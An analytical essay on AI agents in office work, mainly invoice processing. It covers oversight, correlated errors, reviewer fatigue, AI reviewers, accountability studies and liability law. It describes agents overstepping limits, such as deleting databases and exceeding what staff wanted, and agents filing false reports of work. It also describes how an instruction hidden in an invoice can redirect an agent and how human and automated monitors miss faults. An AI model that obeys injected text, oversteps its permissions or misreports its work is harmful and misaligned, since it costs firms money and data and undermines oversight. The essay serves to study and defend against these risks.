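
Fraudsters already deceive human clerks by posing as a supplier and writing that its bank details have changed, but they need a plausible story. An agent might ignore a purchase order just because an invoice included an instruction to do so, which a clerk would be unlikely to do.

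A closer equivalent in software is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate them for language models, because the ability that lets a model interpret a supplier's letter also lets it interpret a command in the letter. Firms can still limit what an agent can do if it follows such a command.

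### The same error in many copies

If a firm replaces twenty clerks with twenty copies of an AI agent, the copies will tend to misread the same things because they share a model and instructions.

Suppose twenty offices each receive ten invoices a month with a new kind of credit note, and each office's clerk has a 10% chance of misunderstanding it. If the clerks decide independently, an average of two will get it wrong, causing 20 faulty payments out of 200. The chance that more than half of the payments are faulty is below one in a million. If the offices instead use copies of one agent that has the same 10% chance of misunderstanding the note, and all the copies read it the same way, the average is still 20 faulty payments, but there is a 10% chance that all 200 are faulty.

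Real copies fall somewhere in between, because the same model can treat the same invoice differently from one run to the next. With n workers who each have a probability p of being wrong, and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of the share who are wrong is

√(p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

For the twenty offices, this is about 7 percentage points if ρ is 0, 17 if ρ is 0.3, and 30 if ρ is 1. Adding more independent clerks brings the figure towards zero, but adding more copies lowers it only to √(p(1 − p)ρ), which is about 16 points when ρ is 0.3.

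Independent clerks also disagree with each other, which exposes errors. If the Leeds office deducts the credit note and the Bristol office adds it, a supplier that deals with both will probably complain. If twenty copies of a model all add it, their work looks consistent. For the same reason, a second copy of the model is a weak check on the first.

Shared design flaws work in much the same way. Every Replit app that kept its development and live data in one database risked the same loss as Lemkin, until Replit changed the platform and corrected the flaw for all its customers. Identical copies make errors easier to correct, since a firm that discovers the misread credit note can correct the agents in all twenty offices in an afternoon, while twenty clerks would each need to learn the new rule.

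The human equivalent is a wrong instruction in the staff manual. Software has many examples. The best known is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes made the fault obvious within hours, but an agent that misreads a credit note keeps making payments, so its error can go unnoticed for longer.

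### Which failures are new

Bad instructions, gamed measures and overstepped authority are old problems, and firms can still address them in the usual ways, by writing clearer instructions, judging work by more than one measure, and locking whatever nobody should touch. The main difference with agents is speed, since an agent that misunderstands "clear the backlog" may finish the job before a colleague questions what it is doing.

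False reports are also a familiar problem, but firms have relied heavily on knowing their staff to catch them. Managers learn whose word they can trust, and most employees don't claim to have made a phone call that never happened. An agent's past accuracy gives no such assurance about its next report, so firms have to check far more reports against independent records than before.

An accounts department usually relies on several people seeing the same supplier's papers over time to catch errors. This protection weakens when copies of one model replace those people, because the copies can all make the same error. The problem is new to accounts departments but familiar to the people who run their computers. Software teams release a change to a few users first and watch what happens. An accounts department could do the same with a new version of its agent.

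Attacks through hostile text are the most plausibly new kind of failure. Fraud training teaches staff to look for implausible stories and odd requests, not for sentences that only a machine will read or obey. Engineers know the problem from SQL injection, but the fix they use there does not work for agents. Some existing controls would still limit the damage. For example, if a clerk phones the supplier on a known number before anyone changes its bank details, the check works equally well whether an agent or a person accepted the fraudulent request.

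These cases do not show how often agents fail. Lemkin posted about his experiment as it happened, and Replit's chief executive replied in public, so the case became widely known. The engineer Vanlightly writes that he stumbled on a second case a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a man who was trying it out. A firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier has good reason to keep quiet. Collections such as the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page draw on public reports, so they include only incidents that somebody chose to publicise, and they do not count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Without that count, readers cannot tell whether ten deleted databases came from a thousand projects, which would be alarming, or from ten million, which would be much less so.

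The Reddit figures have the same weakness. Failures appeared in 2.7% of the posts, but that is a share of conversations rather than tasks, and the model that sorted the posts missed about a third of the failures. A firm can get a usable failure rate only from its own records, by checking a random sample of finished invoices with the bank and the supplier.

Lemkin kept using agents. By 2026 he was running his company with three people and more than 21 agents, according to SaaStr. He is hardly neutral, since Replit's leaders had spoken at his conference. But his choice fits the survey by Mittal and colleagues, in which people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious, and were more willing to delegate again, than people who had only read about it.

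## Checking the work, and how many agents one person can supervise

A firm has to pay somebody to check its agents' work to learn how often they fail, and that person's time limits how many agents the firm can run. The person can approve each step before the agent takes it, inspect every finished result, inspect a sample of the results, or handle only the cases that the agent escalates (passes to a person to decide).

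| Way of checking | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | A harmful action before it takes effect, such as an email to the wrong supplier | Mistakes spread over several steps that each look reasonable | Attention at every step, while the agent waits |
| Inspecting each result | Faults that show in the memo or its supporting papers | Side effects along the way, and anything the memo leaves out | The same time for every case, however good the agent is |
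| Sampling results | Common errors, and the overall fault rate | Most individual faults | As much time as the firm chooses |
| Handling exceptions | Cases the agent recognises as doubtful | Whatever the agent gets wrong with confidence | Depends on how often the agent escalates |

Firms can mix these. In the invoice example, the agent holds odd invoices for a clerk, and a manager also approves every payment.

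Sampling is much better at catching common errors than rare ones. A sample of 36 invoices has a 98% chance of including an error that affects one invoice in ten, but only a 4% chance of including one that affects one in a thousand. Reviewing only the cases that the agent escalates can take very little work, but it gives the firm no information about the other cases, including any invoice that the agent has confidently matched to the wrong order.

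### Why people stop noticing

People had trouble supervising machines long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where automatic systems ran the process and human operators watched for trouble. She cited "vigilance" studies, which had found that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concluded that people cannot reliably monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it, which leaves the problem of who notices when the alarm stops working.

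One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" on an agent's work takes even less thought.

She also warned that skills fade without use. Plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run the process by hand, and she doubted that the next generation would have the same knowledge. A clerk who has matched invoices for ten years can often tell when one looks strange, but someone who has only reviewed an agent's memos may not be able to.

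The half-hour limit applies to tasks in which almost nothing happens. It does not carry over directly to invoices, because a reviewer who finds a fault in one case out of five has plenty to do. But faults become rarer as the agent improves. At 36 cases a day, the reviewer finds about seven faults a day if 20% of cases are faulty, and only one every five or six days if 0.5% are. After a week of sound work, reading the next memo closely feels like a waste of time, and it usually turns up no fault.

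Fluent writing makes this worse. A reviewer slows down at a blank field or a question mark in a clerk's work, but an agent's wrong memo may have no such signs. In an Asana survey covered by ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, six in ten knowledge workers who manage agents said "confidently wrong outputs" made their jobs harder.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice faults in a coding agent's work when no automatic check fails. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a fault that made a check fail, and sometimes code with a fault that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the faults that made a check fail, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident. Some of those who missed them had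 run only generic checks, and others had found evidence of the fault and misread it.

The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The studies are small and the experiment covers only programming, but the pattern is close to what Bainbridge described.

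### What people approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and users are right to approve them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do not approve everything. But plans may give people more to disagree with, and users probably reject some of them because they have changed their minds.

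In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. An automated check, which uses a model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

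Testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so human approval would have added almost nothing to the check. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

One reason to discount this result is that Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. Another is that the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. The automated check also did less well on real cases. An earlier version missed 17% of the 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, and the company wrote that the check was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. Still, a careful reviewer would need to do several times better than the testers for step-by-step approval to offer much protection.

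Many users stop approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9% of the agent's work steps. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Experienced users may also give the agent different tasks than new users do.

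Approving too readily may also be a sign of overload. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand.

A firm can test whether its reviewers are really checking the agent's work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and having someone recheck a sample of their decisions. It also suggests planting harmless but wrong proposals, which the system blocks even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers do approve them, the agent in practice has more autonomy than the firm's policy allows. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising the failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the machine. Planted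 proposals probably avoid most of that problem if the firm tells reviewers to expect some and reveals each one afterwards.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to checking at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

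The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. When He et al. compared AI users with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of the gain was a factor of 1.46.

Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

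| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and they approved most of the extra work without comment. The share of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total volume tripled, so roughly nine times as many went unreviewed.

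He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, despite the fall from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, did not rise. These results could mean that the company had been reviewing more than it needed to, or that people were finding fewer faults because they were reading less code. The researchers rule out only a sudden drop in quality, since their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. An accounts department should be even more careful with measures like these, because a supplier who has been paid twice may not report it.

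The company is a single case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. But among people who operated fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in a fixed set of active projects. This suggests that the number of agents per person may matter more than whether a change came from AI.

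In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from humans, even though all five agents' work was merged faster on average.

The extra code may not reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised recorded code changes by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and finished releases by 30%. App stores also had more new apps,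 but total use of new apps did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to human work further down the line, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, the output of one stage, X, combines with human effort at the next, H, and their estimates imply that one is a poor substitute for the other. If both have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of the next stage is

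Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

With X and H both starting at 1, tripling the code without adding human effort raises output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The data fit this explanation but do not prove it, because deciding what is worth releasing also takes time, and customers may not want more releases. Pull requests come midway through this process, so the doubling that He and colleagues measured might have led to a much smaller increase in what reached the company's customers.

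### How many agents one reviewer can cover

An accounts department with a fixed number of reviewers faces the same limit. Its span of control is the number of agents that one person can supervise adequately. Suppose a reviewer has T minutes a day, each agent returns v cases, and reviewing a case takes t minutes. If the reviewer checks a share k of the cases, one person can cover

N = T/(vkt) agents.

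If a share q of the cases are faulty and the reviewer misses a share m of the faults in the cases they check, the number of faults that get through each day is

Nvq(1 − k(1 − m)).

Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes a day, each review takes 10 minutes, and each agent returns 12 cases a day. One person can then review all the work of three agents. If 20% of cases are faulty and the reviewer misses a quarter of the faulty cases they check, 1.8 of the 7.2 daily faults get through. Reviewing only one case in four lets the same person cover 12 agents, but they then catch only 5.4 of the 28.8 daily faults, and 23.4 get through.

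| Arrangement | Agents | Cases a day | Faults that get through | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 3 | 36 | 1.8 | 5% |
| Review one in four at random | 12 | 144 | 23.4 | 16% |
| Review 36 escalated cases that contain 60% of the faults | 12 | 144 | 15.8 | 11% |
| Review nothing | 12 | 144 | 28.8 | 20% |

The firm gets four times as much work and 13 times as many faults. In the earlier example of a disputed invoice, a review costs $10 and an undetected fault costs $200. At those figures, each extra review prevents an average loss of $30, so having one reviewer supervise 12 agents loses more money than it saves until the fault rate drops below about 7%.

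Even three agents may be too many. If each rejected case takes the reviewer another 20 minutes to sort out, the average case takes 13 minutes of the reviewer's time, and one person can supervise only 2.3 agents. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is as alert in the sixth hour as in the first.

The reviewer could instead skim all 144 cases at two and a half minutes each. That beats random sampling only if skimming catches more than 19% of the faults. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Checking invoices is a different task, but this result suggests that skimming every case can catch fewer faults than checking a quarter of them properly.

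Escalation does better than random sampling when the agent recognises its difficult cases. In the table's third arrangement, the reviewer sees the same number of cases but finds more faults. If the escalated cases contained only 25% of the faults, the result would be no better than choosing at random. To find out what share of the faults they contain, the firm has to keep checking some of the cases that the agent did not escalate.

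Checking a small sample of cases takes a while to produce a useful estimate of an agent's fault rate. If a reviewer who never missed anything found no faults in 36 randomly chosen cases, the true rate could still be as high as 8%. A reviewer who misses a quarter of faults will underestimate the rate, reporting 15% when it is 20%. For measuring the agent's performance, a few slow, thorough reviews are probably more useful than many ordinary ones.

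One person can supervise more agents far more safely when the agents do better work than when the reviewer checks less of it. If only 2% of cases were faulty, a reviewer sampling the work of 12 agents would let through 2.3 faults a day, not many more than the 1.8 that get past a full review of three poor agents. Even if the reviewer missed 95% of the faults in the sample because faults were so rare, the total would rise only to 2.8 a day.

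### Automated tests and AI reviewers

Automated tests can check every case at almost no cost, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. In accounts payable, a program can confirm that an invoice adds up, that nobody has already paid it, that the bank details match the supplier's record, and that the warehouse has logged the delivery. The delivery check would expose a fluent memo about a delivery that never took place. Tests also help the people who review the work, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily noticed a fault once a check had failed. Bainbridge similarly wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously.

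In the example with 12 agents and sampling, tests that caught half the faults before review would cut the number getting through from 23.4 to 11.7 a day, provided somebody corrected the rejected cases. But tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. No simple program can tell whether a supplier has a good reason for raising its prices, and a reviewer who sees that all the tests passed can be less inclined to ask.

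An AI reviewer can read the explanation and form a judgment, but it may share the worker's blind spots. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss a quarter of faults. If their misses are independent, 6% of faults get past both, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 16% do.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured how much a different model adds to a review by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4, from a different developer, found 56.7%, so even the best pair missed more than four errors in ten. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come more from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer than from its independence. A cheaper model from another developer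 did no better than Opus. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Song is the only author and his records for the same-model reviews are incomplete.

Other research gives less reason to rely on using a reviewer model from a different supplier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. If that continues, better AI reviewers will miss fewer faults, but a larger share of those they miss will be faults the worker agent also missed.

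Later work suggests that choosing another developer may not help at all. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two made many of the same mistakes. Studies have variously used multiple-choice questions, preferences between answers and planted errors, which may explain why their results differ. A firm can test this on its own work by planting faults in old invoices and counting how many both the worker and the reviewer miss.

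AI review does not necessarily reduce the work of people downstream either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined pull requests checked by GitHub's Copilot Reviewer. Compared with pull requests that had no such review, those written by humans were about 4% more likely to be merged at any given moment, while those written by bots were 21.5% less likely. The bots may have submitted worse code, but someone still had to deal with those pull requests.

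A check is more independent if it uses information the worker did not have, such as what a clerk learns by phoning the warehouse about a delivery.

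## Who is held responsible when an agent errs

Being accountable for an outcome means having to answer for it and facing possible sanctions. When a wrong payment gets past every check, the person or thing that people blame may not be the party that an employer can discipline or a court can order to pay.

### What happens when managers review an "AI employee"

In January 2026 Wiles and colleagues tested whether managers check work differently when they think an AI employee produced it. About a week earlier they had surveyed 1,261 managers, 23% of whom worked at firms that list AI agents on an organisation chart. They invited the same managers to review up to five documents with planted errors in 20 minutes. Human resources managers read job descriptions and finance managers read budgets.

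Only the stated author of the documents varied between groups. One group of managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The managers then divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership, the AI system and anyone else.

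Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought they were reviewing an AI employee's work were almost exactly as good at finding errors as those who thought it came from a tool.

The effects appeared among managers whose firms already list agents on their charts. According to the public abstract on Wiles's research page, *Works in Progress*, the AI employee label reduced error catching among these managers by 16% and increased their requests for further review by 44%. They also assigned about 9 points less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. The table below uses figures from the researchers' preliminary draft of March 2026. Its right-hand column adds the estimated effect of the label to the average for the AI tool.

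| Managers whose firms list agents on charts | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of planted errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The 16% refers to the accuracy score, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. A manager who flags every line would find all the errors but score badly.

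The rise in requests for review may be less worrying than it sounds. When nothing was at stake, nearly everyone asked for another review, so the researchers tied the choice to bonus tickets. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers in this subgroup caught about a third of the errors on average, so most of them probably stood to gain by asking. By the researchers' scoring, the AI employee label made these managers about 17 percentage points more likely to make the right choice.

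O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, says managers make the extra requests because they don't trust their own corrections, and that this uses up the time the agent was meant to save. The criticism is unfair because the corrections were poor. A manager who has missed two-thirds of the errors in a budget should ask for a second opinion, although reading the budget more closely would have been better.

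### How much weight the subgroup can bear

Of the 1,261 managers surveyed, 857 took part in the experiment and 813 passed an attention check. The results on error catching come from the 713 who submitted reviewed documents. If 23% of the 813 came from firms with agents on their charts, that subgroup had about 187 people, or roughly 60 per label.

Each manager saw a randomly chosen label, so a comparison within the subgroup is still fair. But estimates from 60 people are noisy, and researchers can divide a sample in many ways until one division shows something. Wiles and colleagues report four divisions, by whether the firm lists agents, by daily AI use, by industry and by firm size. They ran the last three to see whether another trait could explain the result, and none gave the same pattern. If the label had no effect on anyone, four independent divisions would still produce at least one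 result significant at the 5% level about 19% of the time for each outcome.

A simple correction is to multiply each p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, by the number of divisions, which is four here. The draft's estimates imply p-values of about 0.004 for requests for review, 0.03 for the accuracy score, and between 0.06 and 0.08 for the two shifts in responsibility. After the correction, only the rise in requests stays below 0.05. The shifts in responsibility got much of the attention, but the evidence for them was the weakest even before the correction.

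Wiles and colleagues had a reason to look at this subgroup. They argue that a label should affect behaviour mainly when people take it seriously, and that managers are more likely to do so if their own firm lists agents on its organisation chart. A prediction made before seeing the data would be much stronger evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards. But the public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), mentions neither this division nor the question about responsibility. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers planned either one in advance.

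The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves, whereas ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. People might reasonably feel less responsible for a draft they did not start, and check less when its author has a longer record. But the human Alex was also described as having been there for six months, and accuracy did not fall for that group, so length of service alone probably does not explain the result.

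Most readers will have seen a simpler version of the finding. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarizes the researchers' *Harvard Business Review* article, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. It describes a study of more than 1,200 managers but doesn't mention the subgroup. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) and O'Donnell do the same. The 18% may refer to the share of errors found, which fell by about 19% in the draft. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, is more careful and says that the overall differences were insignificant.

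HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* also notes that the label barely affected most managers. It describes the paper's July 2026 version, which has a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and the same 16% figure. The article says that only the human employee's work got the careful scrutiny one would expect. But in the March draft, managers across the whole sample were no better at finding errors in the human's work than in the tool's.

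Sources also differ on the evidence that calling AI a teammate harms people's sense of professional identity. The BCG Henderson Institute's introduction to the *Harvard Business Review* article lists this harm among the findings of a randomised experiment, but in the draft it comes from the survey. Managers in the survey whose leaders described AI as a teammate reported more uncertainty about their identity and less trust in how the firm would use AI. The label may not be the cause, because leaders who talk this way may also be planning to cut jobs, which would unsettle staff whatever the leaders called the software.

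The experiment is reasonable evidence that an employee label can change how some managers review work, but much weaker evidence that the label makes managers in general catch 16% or 18% fewer errors.

### Why responsibility might move to the AI

Wiles and colleagues attribute the result to what a label implies about the work. Managers regard a mistake they make in a spreadsheet as their own, but when they approve a subordinate's work, they can regard a mistake as partly the subordinate's. Earlier research suggests that people examine information more closely when they expect someone to judge them for the decision, so a manager who feels less answerable may read less closely.

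Unlike a human subordinate who takes on some of the manager's responsibility, an AI agent has no bonus or promotion to lose. Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge", a gap between who people think is responsible and who can face consequences. One manager they interviewed said that the firm wouldn't give the AI a poor review or withhold its bonus, but that the mistake was still the technology's and not the human's. According to Krass, another manager told them that when an agent named Kevin made errors, colleagues asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

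The researchers also draw on a distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information that determines the decision. In the invoice example, the manager has formal authority because no money moves without their approval. But if the manager approves whatever the memo recommends, the agent has most of the real authority. A label that encourages the manager to rely on the memo would give the agent more real authority, even with the same permissions.

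This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not confirm it. The managers assigned responsibility after finishing the task, so those who suspected they had done badly may have blamed the AI to feel better about it. Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road" because they felt the work was already not their job. They could equally have trusted ALEX-3 too much at first and then noticed how little they had checked. Asking about responsibility before the review would help to distinguish these explanations.

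### Clear roles without the employee label

According to the BCG Henderson Institute, leaders who adopt the "employee" label hope it will make AI feel less foreign to workers, or show investors and customers that the firm is ambitious. In an early attempt, the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees", then partly backed down (Fortune, 2026).

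*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) makes a more practical case for treating agents more like employees than like new technology. A firm would give each agent a defined role, clear boundaries and regular evaluations, make accountability explicit, and keep people responsible for oversight and risk. Fuller argues that this helps leaders decide what to leave to people, helps staff understand the agent's contribution, and improves adoption.

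These are sensible steps, and a firm that first tries its invoice agent on a few suppliers will probably find problems sooner than one that puts it straight into full use. A firm can take them without calling the agent an employee. It could list the agent in its software register as "invoice matching", with the name of the person who answers for it, the records it can change, the tests it has passed and the date of its next review. The accounts department would understand what the agent does just as clearly, and nobody would be tempted to hold it responsible for mistakes as if it were a person.

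The experiment provides a little support for the label. Across the whole sample, the label made managers about 11 percentage points more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, up from 58%. It did not raise their intention to adopt AI, but about 90% of managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt it, so there was little room for an increase. A firm with more reluctant staff might see a different result. Greater comfort can also be a drawback in managers who have to check invoices for errors.

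Managers in the subgroup took less responsibility for ALEX-3's work even though it already had a named supervisor, a place on the organization chart and defined duties. This is the most awkward detail for the label's defenders. Supervising an agent evidently doesn't feel the same as being answerable for its mistakes. Wiles and colleagues therefore recommend that firms hold a person responsible for each agent's work and set minimum standards for review, so that asking for a second opinion does not replace a proper first review.

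Nobody seems to have tested whether a named owner and a review standard would cancel out the label's effect. If they did, firms could use whichever label they liked. Until then, a firm can get most of what Fuller wants by giving its agents a dull name, without giving anything up. Many firms already present AI in more than one way. Among managers whose firms list agents on organization charts, 76% said that the firm presents AI as a tool, and 51% that it presents AI as a teammate.

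### Courts have not accepted the agent as a defendant

A customer or supplier harmed by an agent's error needs someone to sue, whatever managers feel about who is to blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia considered whether a company could avoid liability by blaming its software.

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the same website that said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused.

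Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

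The decision is famous partly because the airline's argument was so bad. It does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information, whereas an invoice agent takes actions. The claim, for negligent misrepresentation, succeeded because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers did not hold that a company must pay for every error its software makes. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better case, though it would still have had to explain why the two parts of its website gave conflicting information.

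California has since barred the argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers both the firm that uses an agent and the company that built it.

The bill does not make anyone automatically liable, so the claimant still has to prove a case. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. Suppose the invoice agent wrongly tells a supplier's bank that the supplier is insolvent, and the bank withdraws a loan. Under the bill, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided to send the email on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable firm would have predicted such an email. Because agents choose steps that nobody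 listed, arguments over what was foreseeable will probably replace much of the argument over autonomy.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is voluntary and also treats people as ultimately accountable for what agents do. It recommends that organisations divide responsibilities clearly among those who build, supply and use agents. Such guidance can influence what a court regards as reasonable care, but it cannot replace a ruling, and courts do not yet seem to have decided a leading case about a costly mistake by an office agent.

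In the invoice example, many errors would never reach a court. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the firm still owes the right one, even though software made the mistake. The firm can try to get the money back, but it bears any loss unless its bank, its insurer or the AI supplier agrees to share it. AI suppliers commonly limit their liability by contract, so a firm should know how much it could recover from them before it delegates the work.

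### Why the law of agency does not fit

Lawyers used the word "agent" for centuries before software companies did. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The law of agency determines when the agent's acts bind the principal. It is difficult to apply to AI agents because several of its parts depend on the agent being a person.

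A human agent consents to the role, owes the principal loyalty and care, and may have to compensate the principal for breaking those duties, but an AI agent can neither consent nor owe anything. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

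The limits on a principal's liability are also hard to apply to AI agents. If a clerk orders a sports car in the firm's name, the firm can argue that the clerk had no authority and that the dealer should have realised this. The dealer can then pursue the clerk. If an AI agent exceeds its instructions, the other party can pursue only the firm, and would bear the whole loss if the firm escaped liability by arguing that the agent had no authority. Courts therefore have good reason to be reluctant to accept that argument.

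American law partly answered this question for contracts before language models existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, programs can form a contract on behalf of the people who use them even if no person reviewed the programs' actions. So if the invoice agent emails a supplier to accept a higher price, the firm cannot escape the contract just by showing that no employee saw the email. It could still argue that the email was not an acceptance, or that the supplier must have known it was a mistake.

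That last argument depends on what someone knew, so it is hard to apply when no person was involved. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's platform. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known when writing B2C2's program, found no knowledge of any mistake by the other side, and held Quoine to the trades. They could look to the programmer because the program was deterministic, meaning that it always did what its code specified. A language model's decision to accept a price is not written in advance by a programmer, so a court would have to look elsewhere, perhaps at the person who set the agent's instructions and permissions.

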